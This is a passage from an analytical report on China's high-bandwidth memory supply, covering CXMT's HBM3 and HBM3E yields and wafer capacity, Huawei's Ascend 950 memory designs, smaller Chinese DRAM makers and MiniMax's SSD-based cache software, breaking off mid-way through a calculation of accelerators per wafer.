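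In January 2026, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) attributed delays in volume production to technical barriers and requirements to use Chinese suppliers. Mujtaba reported that CXMT had postponed HBM3 from the first half of the year to the second and had only enough for sample runs. In June, Wang and colleagues wrote that CXMT was still struggling to supply 8-high HBM3 consistently. They thought it increasingly likely that the company would skip HBM3 and concentrate on HBM3E, because customers wanted more competitive memory for their 2027 chips.

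On 31 August, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* was the first to report that CXMT was producing HBM3E, in small quantities. Cambricon and T-Head, Alibaba's chip design arm, were testing the memory with their processors. If the tests go well, the two companies could use it in products from 2027, when CXMT plans to expand production, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports*.

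| Step | Target | Result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM2 production | 2026 | Reported in 2024, evidently in small volume |
| HBM3 samples | Late 2025 | With Huawei by October 2025 |
| HBM3 volume production | First half of 2026 | Missed |
| HBM3E development | Complete in 2027 | Small-scale output reported in August 2026 |
| HBM3E limited production | November or December 2026 | No confirmation |
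| 12-high HBM mass production | 2027 | Not yet due |

CXMT aims to produce 12-high HBM by 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *CXMT targets 12-layer HBM production by 2027, closing gap with Korea* (April 2026). This target matters for the 144 GB Ascend 950DT.

The Information reported in August that CXMT had begun producing HBM3E, but Reuters wrote on 28 October that CXMT was planning to start and expected limited production within two months. In August, CXMT was probably making samples and doing trial runs, with the first batches for sale to follow. Both reports rely on anonymous sources. The Investor noted in September that neither CXMT nor the two chip designers had confirmed the work, and that the volume, yield and detailed specifications were undisclosed.

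CXMT has said little about its progress on HBM. At an investor briefing on 7 September, its general manager, Zhao Lun, promised only to keep advancing HBM in line with the company's technology roadmap and business plans, according to TrendForce's *CXMT Starts LPDDR6 Mass Production at 12,800Mbps* (2026). On 25 November, Downing wrote that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume yet.

If CXMT's HBM3E performs like HBM3, the company is roughly where it planned to be with HBM3 at least six months earlier. On paper it is late with HBM3 and early with HBM3E, but that difference would be partly one of naming. In July 2026, Samsung was already expanding HBM4 sales and had sent HBM4E samples to major customers.

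### What the HBM3E samples can do

The only reported yield and test results for CXMT's HBM3E come from Reuters. Two people familiar with the matter put the yield at 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. At those rates, CXMT has to start making between 2.3 and 3.5 times as many chips as SK Hynix to get the same number of good ones.

Reuters doesn't specify whether the yield refers to single dies or finished stacks. If it covers the whole process, it is in line with the 25% that Wang and colleagues model for HBM3. If it covers only the dies, then with a 70% stacking yield, between 14% and 21% of dies would end up in working stacks.

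One of the sources said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than SK Hynix's HBM3E. Reuters does not explain whether the source meant bandwidth, power use or something else. If the source meant bandwidth, four stacks would fall short of the 4 TB/s that Huawei advertises for the 950DT. Huawei would then have to sell a slower chip or find a way to get more bandwidth from each stack.

Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to use custom HBM that departs from the JEDEC standards. They think this will let the two companies close the bandwidth gap, but they don't describe the design. One possibility is a wider connection. A stack with the usual 1,024 data pins has to run each pin at 7.8 gigabits per second to deliver 1 TB/s, which is faster than the HBM3 standard allows. With 2,048 pins, 3.9 gigabits per second would be enough. The wider connection would need denser wiring in the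 package and a new interface on the processor, so Huawei couldn't simply add it to an existing chip.

CXMT has sent customers two versions of its HBM3E, a standard design and an updated one meant to raise the yield. Reuters doesn't link the yield or the test result to either version, so the updated one may already do better.

One source says CXMT's memory is also likely to cost more than comparable foreign memory. This would be a serious weakness in an open market, but Chinese chip designers have to pay grey-market prices for foreign memory, so CXMT could charge more than SK Hynix and still be their cheapest supplier. Wang and colleagues think Chinese designers would still prefer foreign HBM3 or HBM3E when they can get it, and expect only Huawei, Cambricon and a few startups to adopt CXMT's memory.

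Reuters' figures are more believable than some earlier, more favorable ones. In October 2025, DIGITIMES mentioned reports that CXMT's yield on HBM3 samples was only slightly below Samsung's. If so, CXMT probably would not have missed its HBM3 target and then struggled to reach a 30% yield on the next generation. Low yields also fit with everything else known about its output. Still, Reuters relied on two anonymous sources, which is weak evidence for a number that most forecasts of Chinese supply depend on.

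### The DRAM processes behind the stacks

CXMT got a head start in making DRAM by building on technology from Qimonda, a German DRAM maker that went bankrupt in 2009. When Zhu Yiming, a chip entrepreneur, and the Hefei city government launched CXMT in 2016, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron dominated the industry and held most of the relevant patents. CXMT licensed a large set of Qimonda's patents, obtained about 2.8 terabytes of technical documents and hired a former Qimonda vice president as a consultant. Wang and colleagues think that people, including Chinese engineers returning from American companies and recruits from South Korea and Taiwan, have mattered more than documents to CXMT's later progress.

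Qimonda was less useful to CXMT for HBM, because it collapsed four years before SK Hynix built the first HBM chip. CXMT has probably had to work out much more of HBM production on its own.

The DRAM industry names its recent manufacturing generations 1x, 1y, 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c, each of which fits more memory into a given area. CXMT uses its own names:

- **G4** is a 16-nanometre process, roughly equal to 1z. Wang and colleagues expect it to produce most of CXMT's output in 2026.
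- **G5** is a 15-nanometre process, roughly equal to 1a. CXMT announced in September 2026 that G5 had entered mass production.

TechInsights took apart an early G4 product, a 16-gigabit DDR5 die, and measured it at 67 square millimetres, according to Li in *CXMT advances to 16nm DRAM production, pushes 15nm development*. The die is nearly 40% larger than Samsung's equivalent, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-made DDR5 memory chips use less advanced chipmaking technology*, so CXMT gets almost 30% fewer dies from a wafer before defects. In a text on SemiWiki, TechInsights estimated that CXMT was about three years behind the three leading companies, which began mass-producing 16-gigabit DDR5 in 2021.

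G5 has reduced that gap, and CXMT delivered it on schedule. Li had reported plans to finish development in 2025 and begin mass production in late 2026. Luo Xiaodong, a CXMT vice president, said the company's process was now "on par with the most advanced mass-produced nodes", as quoted in Evertiq's *China's CXMT says 5th-gen DRAM platform enters mass production* (2026). His claim is generous if G5 is equivalent to 1a, because SK Hynix had finished developing a phone memory on 1c, two generations later, by March. But CXMT is close to the leaders in finished phone memory. It began mass-producing LPDDR6 in September, and a new Xiaomi phone already uses it.

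### The cost of working without EUV

CXMT made this progress without extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which export controls keep out of China. EUV machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and can print fine circuits in one exposure. CXMT has to use older immersion machines, which use 193-nanometre light. A single exposure on those can't print lines much narrower than about 40 nanometres, so CXMT needs other steps to make finer ones.

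G5 uses self-aligned quadruple patterning, according to *中 CXMT, 삼성·SK하이닉스 추격···초미세 D램 공정 도전* (김, 2026). The factory first prints relatively wide lines. It coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines, leaving two narrow strips of film for each one. Repeating the process turns each strip into two, so every printed line becomes four. The film determines where the final lines go, so the factory doesn't have to align several exposures precisely.

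The drawback is that each round adds deposition, etching and cleaning steps, which occupy tools that CXMT could otherwise use to process more wafers. Small errors in the film's thickness also change the width and spacing of the lines.

Micron made its 1a memory without EUV, so the method works at this generation. But Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to face growing manufacturing and design problems, particularly if it uses G5 for HBM dies. They estimate that CXMT's DDR5 costs over 30% more per bit than the three leading companies' DDR5. That estimate dates from early 2026, when CXMT mostly used G4, and includes the effects of larger dies and lower yields, so the lack of EUV alone doesn't explain the gap.

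G5's arrival is weak evidence of how soon CXMT's HBM will improve. The HBM3 samples that Huawei received in 2025 used the 16-nanometre process, and no public source identifies the one CXMT uses for HBM3E. Established makers often choose older, proven processes for HBM. G5 could make the dies smaller, but it could also lower an already poor yield. It may help sooner indirectly, by producing more ordinary memory per wafer, which would make it easier to spare wafers for HBM.

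### How many wafers go to HBM?

CXMT's total capacity has grown quickly, though estimates differ. CRN Asia's *China's memory makers are playing a long game and it's working* gives 100,000 wafers per month at the start of 2024 and 290,000 at the end of 2025. Wang and colleagues estimate 265,000 for the end of 2025. The table shows their forecast, and the last two columns are calculated from it.

| End of year | All DRAM, wafers per month | HBM, wafers per month | HBM's share | Left for ordinary DRAM |
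|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% | 260,000 |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% | 320,000 |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% | 365,000 |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% | 400,000 |

These are year-end levels, so average capacity over each year is lower. If HBM capacity grew steadily through 2026, for example, it would average 17,500 wafers per month.

By the end of 2026, CXMT would have nearly as much total capacity as Micron, which Wang and colleagues put at 385,000 wafers per month, but it would produce much less memory. They expect CXMT to have about 17% of the world's DRAM wafer capacity at the end of 2027 but to ship 12% of the bits that year. Part of this difference comes from comparing a year-end level with a full year's shipments, and part from CXMT's older processes and lower yields.

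The investment research firm Citrini Research also expects CXMT's capacity to be 350,000 wafers per month at the end of 2026. It forecasts 950,000 by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims*. If CXMT is at 500,000 by 2028, it would have to add an average of 225,000 a year over the next two years to meet that forecast, almost three times the annual increase that Wang and colleagues expect up to 2028.

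Lithography machines are the main uncertainty in Citrini's forecast. The MATCH Act, a proposed US law, could cut some Chinese companies off from foreign immersion machines. Citrini expects the Chinese toolmaker SMEE to begin volume production of its own immersion machines around the start of 2027, and thinks a shortage of them won't limit Chinese output after 2028. Tom's Hardware doubts that Chinese tools will produce meaningful volumes of DRAM before the early 2030s, noting that neither SMEE nor its domestic rival SiCarrier has delivered a commercial immersion machine.

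### The claim of 60,000 wafers

Press reports in early 2026 gave a much higher figure for HBM. The South Korean newspaper ET News reported that CXMT was converting about 20% of its DRAM output to HBM, according to Newsquawk's *China's CXMT plans to mass-produce 12-high HBM next year*. *CXMT to Dedicate 20% of Production to HBM3 in 2026* (2026), a short news digest written with an AI tool, put this at about 60,000 wafers per month. That implies a total of 300,000, which matches DIGITIMES's forecast for 2026, so the 60,000 may just be the planned 20% multiplied by that forecast.

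CXMT's accounts show that it wasn't selling HBM from anything close to 60,000 wafers per month in the first half of 2026. TrendForce reported that LPDDR brought in 65.86% of CXMT's main revenue and DDR 31.60%, which leaves about 2.5% for HBM and everything else. Total revenue was 150.3 billion yuan ($22.4 billion), according to CCPIT's *CXMT sees rising global DRAM market share* (2026), so HBM sales can't have exceeded about $570 million unless CXMT counted some of them as DDR.

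At the yields Wang and colleagues assume, each wafer gives about 17 HBM3 stacks of 16 GB. Six months at 60,000 wafers per month would produce about 6 million stacks, worth about $1.5 billion even at $15 per GB, which is far below the recent grey-market price. At $15 per GB, sales of $570 million correspond to at most 23,000 wafers per month, and a higher price would mean fewer. HBM was probably only part of the remaining revenue, so the true number should be lower.

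This doesn't rule out a rapid increase in the second half, and it excludes stacks that CXMT made but hadn't sold. But CXMT was only planning limited HBM3E production in October, so it's very unlikely to have reached 60,000 wafers per month by the end of the year. The 20% figure makes more sense as an early ambition. Wang and colleagues don't expect HBM to reach that share until the end of 2028.

DIGITIMES reported that CXMT had transferred its base die technology to outside manufacturers, including Nexchip, a company backed by the Hefei authorities. This slightly favours higher output, because CXMT can use all of its own HBM wafers for the DRAM layers if those manufacturers make the base dies.

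### Why ordinary DRAM is so tempting

CXMT's profits in 2026 came almost entirely from ordinary memory. *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026) puts its third-quarter gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, at 89.5%. The margin for all of 2025 was 37.8%. Most of the improvement came from higher prices. In the first quarter of 2026, for example, CXMT shipped only 11% more bits than in the previous quarter but charged 57% more for them.

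Wang and colleagues estimate that a wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as many bits as a comparable wafer of HBM. In June, they concluded that CXMT earned much higher margins on ordinary DRAM and that moving many wafers to HBM would bring little profit.

Counterpoint put the average price of DRAM in the third quarter at $1.90 per gigabit, or about $15 per GB. With a third as many bits per wafer, HBM would need to sell for roughly $46 per GB, or $1,100 for a 24 GB stack, to bring in the same revenue per wafer.

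CXMT's low HBM yields probably raise that threshold. A wafer holds about 970 of CXMT's 67-square-millimetre DDR5 dies. If 80% work, in line with the yield DIGITIMES reported, the wafer provides about 1,560 GB. That is nearly six times the roughly 270 GB that a wafer of 8-high HBM3 provides after the losses Wang and colleagues assume. At that ratio, HBM would have to sell for $87 per GB, or about $2,100 for a 24 GB stack, and more to cover the cost of stacking.

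Both thresholds are well below the $4,000 a stack that the Shenzhen broker quoted in November. If CXMT could charge even two-thirds of that, HBM might already earn as much per wafer as ordinary DRAM. But CXMT is unlikely to get that much for large volumes, because its memory is slower than what smugglers sell, its biggest customers can bargain, and a large new supply would lower the grey-market price. The calculation still suggests that the commercial case against HBM weakened during 2026, at least for the first small batches.

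CXMT may also need HBM once the shortage ends. In 2025, before ordinary DRAM became so expensive, SK Hynix had a gross margin of 60.4%, while Samsung, Micron and CXMT were close to 40%. Wang and colleagues attribute SK Hynix's lead to its larger HBM business. Counterpoint thinks CXMT could lose more revenue share as its rivals sell more HBM4.

### The stock-market listing

In July 2026, CXMT priced its shares at 8.66 yuan for its listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, which specialises in technology companies. China Daily's *Chinese chipmaker sets Shanghai IPO price* (2026) put the expected proceeds at 57.9 billion yuan (more than $8 billion), which would make it one of the largest semiconductor listings on that market.

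The prospectus set out plans to spend 29.5 billion yuan, with 20.5 billion for upgrades to production lines and DRAM technology and 9 billion for longer-term DRAM research. Wang and colleagues found no mention of HBM in it. TrendForce, however, cites a Phoenix News report that HBM and advanced packaging are priorities for the 9 billion yuan in research money. Phoenix may have relied on a source other than the prospectus. Even if the report is right, that money is for research, and CXMT has not announced any funding from the listing for an HBM production line.

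The absence of HBM from the prospectus is only weak evidence about CXMT's plans. CXMT has political reasons not to advertise HBM, because doing so could encourage Washington to add it to the Entity List. It can also pay for HBM lines without naming them in a prospectus. The sale was due to raise almost twice the amount in the plan, and CXMT's profit in the first half of 2026 alone was 77.6 billion yuan.

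### What the state wants

The Chinese government wants domestic HBM because the country's AI chip companies can't get enough abroad. It also has considerable influence over CXMT. State investment funds hold well over 30% of the company even after the listing, and Hefei's funds supported it through nearly a decade of losses. Investors who accepted those losses for strategic reasons might also accept lower profits from HBM.

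But the government also wants to replace imported ordinary memory, which China's phone, computer and server makers need in huge quantities. Guo Tao, an AI specialist interviewed by China Daily, argues that CXMT should prioritise ordinary DRAM for now and use the profits to fund HBM research. Alibaba, a customer that owns nearly 4% of CXMT, has an interest in both kinds of memory. It buys CXMT's ordinary DRAM for data centres, and its T-Head unit is testing the HBM3E.

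Wang and colleagues account for government pressure in their forecast of 55,000 wafers for 2027 and 100,000 for 2028, so it is partly a prediction about politics. CXMT would probably make less HBM if it put more weight on profit. Stronger pressure from Beijing could lead it to make more, if it can get the tools.

Existing commitments make a sudden switch difficult. TrendForce cites a report that CXMT's capacity is fully booked through 2027. In November, the company's chief executive, Cao Kanyu, said it had signed long-term supply agreements with several major customers (Zhang 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*). However, Zhao Lun told investors that CXMT can "dynamically adjust product mix and production pace", according to Dow Jones' *CXMT Highlights Smartphone, AI Advances as Market Share Climbs*.

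HBM is therefore likely to depend mainly on new capacity. In Wang and colleagues' forecast, HBM takes 29% of the wafers CXMT adds in 2026, 36% in 2027 and 56% in 2028. CXMT could follow that path and still make more ordinary DRAM every year. The 2028 share would be the hardest to reach. If ordinary memory is still as scarce then as in 2026, CXMT would need much better yields, high HBM prices or firm government pressure to devote that many wafers to HBM.

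## Can other Chinese makers or different memory fill the gap?

Huawei could depend less on CXMT by buying HBM from other Chinese makers or using memory that is easier to produce. The other makers are unlikely to supply much before 2028. Using easier-to-produce memory already greatly reduces the need for HBM, because about half the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects in 2026 probably contain something close to LPDDR. Those chips suit prefill but are much slower at decode. Software can also cut the amount of HBM each user needs.

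### The smaller memory makers

XMC, a Wuhan chipmaker controlled by the flash memory company YMTC, seems closest to joining CXMT as an HBM supplier. Epoch AI describes XMC as only beginning to increase HBM production, and assumes that it makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. A tenth of Wang and colleagues' forecast for CXMT is 3,000 wafers per month at the end of 2026. In May 2024, Reuters reported the same figure from company records for a plant that XMC planned to build. The plan makes Epoch AI's assumption reasonable but doesn't show that the plant has reached full output.

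Even at full output, XMC would add little. At the yields assumed for CXMT, 3,000 wafers per month would produce about 610,000 stacks of 16 GB a year, less than 5% of the foreign stockpile. XMC's yields would probably be lower, since it is a newcomer and CXMT has made DRAM for years.

Unlike CXMT, YMTC has experience with high-volume copper-to-copper bonding, which it uses to join a wafer of memory cells to a wafer of control circuits in its flash chips. Reuters reported in September 2025 that YMTC planned to enter DRAM and was developing TSVs. But DRAM stores data in tiny capacitors that flash doesn't have, so YMTC would have to learn a new manufacturing process or bond another company's dies.

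Swaysure and JHICC are further from supplying HBM. Swaysure is a DRAM start-up in Shenzhen. In 2025, the Financial Times linked Huawei to a group of chip plants there, including Swaysure's, but Huawei has denied ties to the company. JHICC, a DRAM maker in Fujian province, lost access to American equipment in 2018 after Micron accused it of stealing trade secrets. Epoch AI expects XMC, Swaysure and JHICC to have meaningful HBM capacity by 2030, but gives no figure for any of them.

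| Maker | What is established | What is only reported or assumed | Earliest plausible HBM volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| XMC | Subsidiary of YMTC | 3,000 HBM wafers per month; all output to Huawei | 2027, in small volume |
| YMTC | Mass-produces flash memory with hybrid bonding | Plans for DRAM and TSVs | 2028 or 2029 |
| Swaysure | DRAM start-up in Shenzhen | Ties to Huawei, which Huawei denies | 2029 |
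| JHICC | DRAM maker in Fujian | HBM capacity by 2030 | 2029 |

The dates in the last column are rough estimates based on CXMT's progress. CXMT took about two years to go from HBM2 to planning limited production of HBM3E. A company with no known HBM product is unlikely to be much faster, especially if it has worse access to tools than CXMT. YMTC, Swaysure and JHICC are on the Entity List, while CXMT is not.

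Epoch AI cites some estimates that put China's total DRAM capacity at 1.4 million wafers per month by the end of 2030. If Citrini is right that CXMT will account for 950,000 of those wafers, other plants in China would account for 450,000. Some of those plants could be foreign-owned, and most of the 450,000 wafers would probably be used for ordinary DRAM.

### Huawei's own-brand memory

Huawei announced two memories of its own design in September 2025 (王 2026, *华为定制HBM方案曝光*). The 950PR uses HiBL 1.0, the cheaper of the two, which runs at 1.6 TB/s. The 950DT uses HiZQ 2.0, which runs at 4 TB/s and is meant for training and decode. But Huawei doesn't have to make the memory it designs. It could specify the interface and the base die, then buy the DRAM dies or even whole stacks from another company.

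Epoch AI thinks HiBL is closer to LPDDR than to HBM, for two reasons. First, a purported image of the 950PR shows large modules above and below the two processor dies, apparently too far away for HBM. Second, Huawei was mass-producing the 950PR in the first quarter of 2026, when CXMT made very little HBM but plenty of LPDDR. The second reason doesn't depend on the image being genuine.

Reaching 1.6 TB/s would take more than 30 LPDDR5 modules, so HiBL is probably not ordinary phone memory. Epoch AI suggests that CXMT may have designed a custom product for Huawei, since a chip built around one supplier's memory has less need for a standard interface.

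### Who makes HiZQ?

HiZQ's origin is harder to explain because Huawei doesn't name the manufacturer, and Downing found no Chinese maker producing HBM in volume in late November. The stacks could come from CXMT, from XMC, or from Samsung and SK Hynix through the grey market.

Epoch AI concludes that the smaller, 96 GB version of Huawei's 950DT uses 8-high memory stacks instead of 12-high ones, which suits CXMT because shorter stacks are easier to make. This version evidently exists, since vLLM's *MiniMax M3*, a deployment guide for open-source software that runs language models, lists machines with eight 96 GB 950DTs. Huawei's documentation gives the 950DT four stacks. A 144 GB chip with one faulty 36 GB stack would have 108 GB and only 3 TB/s of bandwidth, but Huawei lists both versions at 4 TB/s, so the smaller one probably has four working stacks of 24 GB.

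The first part of this argument is strong, but the link to CXMT is weaker. A 24 GB stack can contain eight 3 GB dies, as Epoch AI supposes, or 12 2 GB dies, which is an ordinary HBM3 configuration. Samsung and SK Hynix also make 8-high, 24 GB HBM3E stacks that run at up to 1.25 TB/s, above the 1 TB/s that each stack in a 950DT must provide. CXMT's HBM3E samples reportedly perform more like HBM3, which would fall short of that requirement at standard speed.

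The timing of the earliest 950DT chips is also consistent with foreign memory. In June 2026, SemiAnalysis published an analysis of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 running on the 950DT, so Huawei probably had some working units by then. The Information didn't report CXMT's first small quantities of HBM3E until the end of August. The early units could instead have used CXMT's HBM3 samples, if Huawei found a way to get enough bandwidth from them.

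The processor's interface limits how freely Huawei can switch suppliers. Standard stacks from Samsung or SK Hynix won't fit the 950DT if it needs a custom connection with extra data pins. They will fit if the connection is standard, but CXMT's stacks may then be too slow. Stan's report that the 960DT will run largely on South Korean memory suggests that at least that chip has a standard interface.

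HiZQ is most likely a specification that more than one maker's stacks can meet. Huawei already used both Samsung and SK Hynix memory in the 910C. Using more than one supplier would also explain how Huawei can ship a few 950DTs before CXMT reaches volume production. A teardown of several 950DTs could settle the question, as it did for the 910C.

### The design for February 2027

Huawei is also working on a very different kind of stack. A team from its Shenzhen offices will present a custom HBM on 16 February 2027 at the International Solid-State Circuits Conference (ISSCC), a leading chip design conference in San Francisco. IT之家's *华为将在ISSCC 2027展示五层混合键合HBM、逻辑芯片3D堆叠等先进技术* (2026) describes the draft programme, which the organisers released on 23 November. Almost all the technical details so far come from the paper's title, which Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in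 Advanced Memory Chip Research* (2026) gives in full. The title lists 64 channels, 4,096 data connections, built-in memory controllers and five layers joined by wafer-on-wafer hybrid bonding.

The 4,096 connections are twice as many as in HBM4 and four times as many as in HBM3. A stack that wide could deliver 1 TB/s with each connection carrying only about 2 gigabits per second. Huawei could therefore get high bandwidth from the slower DRAM that Chinese factories can make. The title doesn't give a speed. At the same conference, Samsung will present an HBM4E stack that runs at 17 gigabits per second per pin, or about 4.4 TB/s in total. To match that bandwidth, Huawei's connections would need to run at 8.5 gigabits per second.

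A memory controller schedules the DRAM's reads, writes and refreshes, and normally occupies part of the processor die. Moving it into the memory stack leaves more of that die for arithmetic, which would be valuable to Huawei because SMIC can't pack transistors as densely as TSMC. Nvidia is doing something similar and claims that custom base dies containing some of the memory control free 25% more processor area for computing, according to Epoch AI.

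Hybrid bonding allows many more connections than solder bumps do. But Huawei's design bonds whole wafers, so the manufacturer can't leave out bad dies, and the yield of a stack is the product of its layers' yields. At CXMT's assumed front-end yield of 35%, only about one five-layer stack in 190 would have no bad die. That share would rise to a third if each layer yielded 80%, and to 59% if each yielded 90%. Spare circuits could save some stacks with bad dies, but bonding would ruin some good ones. 王 notes that wafers need extremely flat surfaces and precise alignment, and that each added layer makes yield harder to control.

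Having only five layers also limits capacity. If one layer holds the controllers, four remain for DRAM. With 3 GB dies, the stack would hold 12 GB, half as much as a stack in a 96 GB 950DT. Huawei would need larger dies or many more stacks to reach the capacities on its roadmap.

Papers at this conference usually report measurements on working silicon, so Huawei probably has at least a few samples. But a research team can get those even at a very low yield. The paper's inclusion in the programme doesn't show what the stack costs, which factory would make the DRAM, or when volume production could start. The Bloomberg report summarised in TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) did not establish how close the design is to commercial production, and 王 could not determine whether the design is connected to the memory planned for Ascend chips.

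The 4,096-connection design is unlikely to be meant for the 960DT if that chip runs largely on standard foreign stacks, because a processor built for 4,096 connections couldn't easily use those stacks. The 970 is a better candidate. Huawei plans to ship it in late 2028 with 14.4 TB/s of bandwidth. Based on that figure, Epoch AI thinks Huawei expects domestic memory to be between HBM3E and HBM4 by then.

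SK Hynix's plans point to a similar or later date. According to an August article on its website, cited by 王, hybrid bonding was expected to enter large-scale use with HBM4E or HBM5. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* names HBM5. SK Hynix can wait because its existing method still works. Huawei has more reason to accept poor yields, and US controls don't cover most of the bonding tools. CXMT is also working on the technique and will present its research on copper-to-copper wafer bonding at the conference. Even so, volume production before late 2028 would be surprising.

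### What slower memory can replace

HiBL is available now and uses very little of CXMT's capacity. If the earlier estimate of 1,560 GB of DDR5 per wafer also holds for HiBL, one wafer supplies about twelve 950PRs before packaging losses. A wafer of HBM, at about 270 GB, supplies fewer than three 96 GB 950DTs. To make 750,000 950PRs in a year with a 20% loss in packaging, Huawei would need about 6,400 wafers per month, around 2% of what CXMT processes.

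A wafer used this way provides more total bandwidth than one used for HBM, about 20 TB/s against 11 TB/s. The main objection to LPDDR is that it spreads its bandwidth over more processors than HBM does. It takes five 950PRs to match the memory bandwidth of two 950DTs, and they need ten processor dies instead of four, as well as more packaging, power and networking. A company that used 950PRs for decode would save scarce memory but use up SMIC's output of processor dies much faster.

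The objection is much weaker for prefill, where both chips should run at nearly the same speed. Nvidia sells a similar chip, the RTX Pro 6000, with the same peak 4-bit arithmetic speed and the same 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth as the 950PR. Epoch AI thinks some American AI companies may already be using it for prefill.

Operators can save HBM this way only if they separate prefill from decode. The vLLM guide describes a setup with one machine for each stage, both containing 950DTs. Using 950PRs for prefill instead would halve the number of chips with HBM. The saving would be smaller for reasoning models.

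It is less clear how much the 950PR's lower memory bandwidth would slow training. At 8-bit precision, the 950PR can do about 625 operations for every byte its memory delivers, and the 950DT can do 250. Nvidia's H100 can do about 590, and many companies have trained large models on it. By this measure, the 950PR isn't unusually short of bandwidth for a training chip. It would still lose time in steps that move a lot of data and do little arithmetic, such as updating the weights. Huawei recommends HiZQ for training, so it presumably considers the difference important.

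Sales of the 950PR are the best evidence that customers will accept slower memory. *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (中财网, 2026), which summarises brokers' research, reports that the chip is in volume production with a target of about 750,000 for the year, and that ByteDance and Alibaba are ordering and testing it. Its price has also risen sharply. But the target doesn't show how many chips have been delivered, and brokers tend to be optimistic about the companies they recommend. According to the same research, production capacity, not demand, is limiting the 950DT, so some customers may be buying 950PRs because they can't get the faster chip.

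Huawei doesn't seem to regard low-bandwidth memory as a long-term replacement. Epoch AI finds no sign in Huawei's roadmap through 2029 that the company intends to use it beyond the 950PR, but says a severe enough shortage could change the plan.

### Software that needs less HBM

Chinese AI companies are also redesigning their models to use less memory. On 3 December 2026, the Shanghai developer MiniMax released M4, a model that can keep much of its key-value cache on solid-state drives (SSDs). SSDs are far slower than HBM, but they use flash memory, which is much cheaper and which YMTC already makes in volume. YMTC could therefore ease the HBM shortage sooner by supplying flash for SSDs than by making HBM.

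MiniMax's M4 can handle a million-token context. If its cache grew at the rate reported for DeepSeek R1, about 1 GB per 32,000 tokens, one user's full context would need roughly 31 GB. A 144 GB accelerator could hold only four caches of that size, with little room left for weights. According to Radar Digital's *MiniMax M4* (2026), MiniMax says its new attention mechanism, MSA2, cuts the cache to a quarter of its size in the previous version.

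Reading all 31 GB from a drive that delivers 10 GB/s would take about three seconds per token, which is far too slow. M4 uses sparse attention, which selects the parts of the cache that matter most for the next token. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, said that only about 0.2% of the data enters the calculation (Chi and Xu, 2026, *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*). That share of 31 GB is 62 MB, which the same drive could deliver in about 6 milliseconds.

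MFlashKV, the component that manages the drives, can hide the rest of the delay by fetching data before the model needs it (杨, 2026, *MiniMax 开源 MFlashKV*). M4 picks the relevant blocks of cache two layers ahead, and the accelerator reads them from the SSDs while still computing the current layer. MiniMax reports that each token takes as long as it would with the whole cache in the accelerator's memory, and that using Chinese SSDs lowers the cost of storing the cache by about 99.4%.

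In MiniMax's own tests, M4 produced 1,589 tokens per second per 950DT while giving each user 100 tokens per second, so each accelerator served about 16 users. Reports differ on how this compares with Nvidia's GB300. Radar Digital reports that M4 on the 950DT has three times the throughput of Kimi K3.1, a rival Chinese model, on the GB300. Downing (2026), in *Huawei’s Ascend 950DT reportedly matches Nvidia GB300 decode speeds on MiniMax M4*, reports that M4 on the 950DT matches rival models on the Nvidia chip. Both comparisons change the model and the hardware at once, so they can't show how the chips compare. They suggest that a model designed around scarce HBM can get much more throughput from each stack.

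Yan also claimed a 55-fold gain in overall efficiency in two months, but Chi and Xu don't explain how MiniMax measured it. The figure presumably combines many changes, so it doesn't mean that China now needs a fifty-fifth as much HBM.

Moving the cache doesn't reduce the memory needed for the weights. M4 has 2.74 trillion weights, about four times as many as DeepSeek R1. The weights alone would fill 29 of the 96 GB 950DTs at one byte each, or 15 at half a byte each. M4 uses only 66 billion weights for any one token, but like R1, it has to keep all its weights in memory. Larger models can therefore use up the memory that better caching saves.

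Other developers are adapting to Huawei's hardware. SemiAnalysis reports that DeepSeek designed V4 partly for inference on Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects that such advances could make slower memory more practical, but notes that they would ease Nvidia's constraints too. They would therefore help China serve more users with the HBM it has, but might not narrow the gap with the United States.

Outside tests should eventually show how much M4's methods reduce HBM use. TechNode's *MiniMax open-sources MFlashKV, shifting AI inference cache from HBM to SSDs* (2026) reports that MiniMax has made MFlashKV open source, but as of 4 December the company had not released M4's weights. Once it does, other companies could run the same model on a 950DT, a 950PR and a GB300, first with the cache in memory and then with it on SSDs.

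## How many accelerators can the memory supply support from 2026 to 2028?

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, of which only 240,000 will contain Chinese HBM. The rest will use the old stockpile, smuggled stacks or slower memory. CXMT has started so late that 240,000 now looks too high, and most of those chips will probably appear in 2027. For 2028, Epoch AI projects that Chinese HBM alone could support nearly a million accelerators, each about as fast on paper as Nvidia's H100. To supply them, CXMT would have to get more than twice as much usable memory from each wafer as it seems to get now.

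### From wafers to accelerators

Written out in full, the calculation is:

accelerators per year = wafers per year × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per stack × stacking yield ÷ stacks per accelerator × packaging yield

The example below applies it to the 96 GB version of the Ascend 950DT, which has four stacks of eight 3 GB dies. It uses a die yield of 35% and a stacking yield of 70%, which Wang and colleagues assume for CXMT's HBM3, and Epoch AI's packaging yield of 80%.

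CXMT hasn't disclosed the size of its HBM dies, so the number per wafer has to come from other products. SK Hynix's HBM3 holds 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre. At that density, a 3 GB die covers 150 square millimetres. A common approximation for the number of whole dies of area A on a round wafer of diameter d is:

dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

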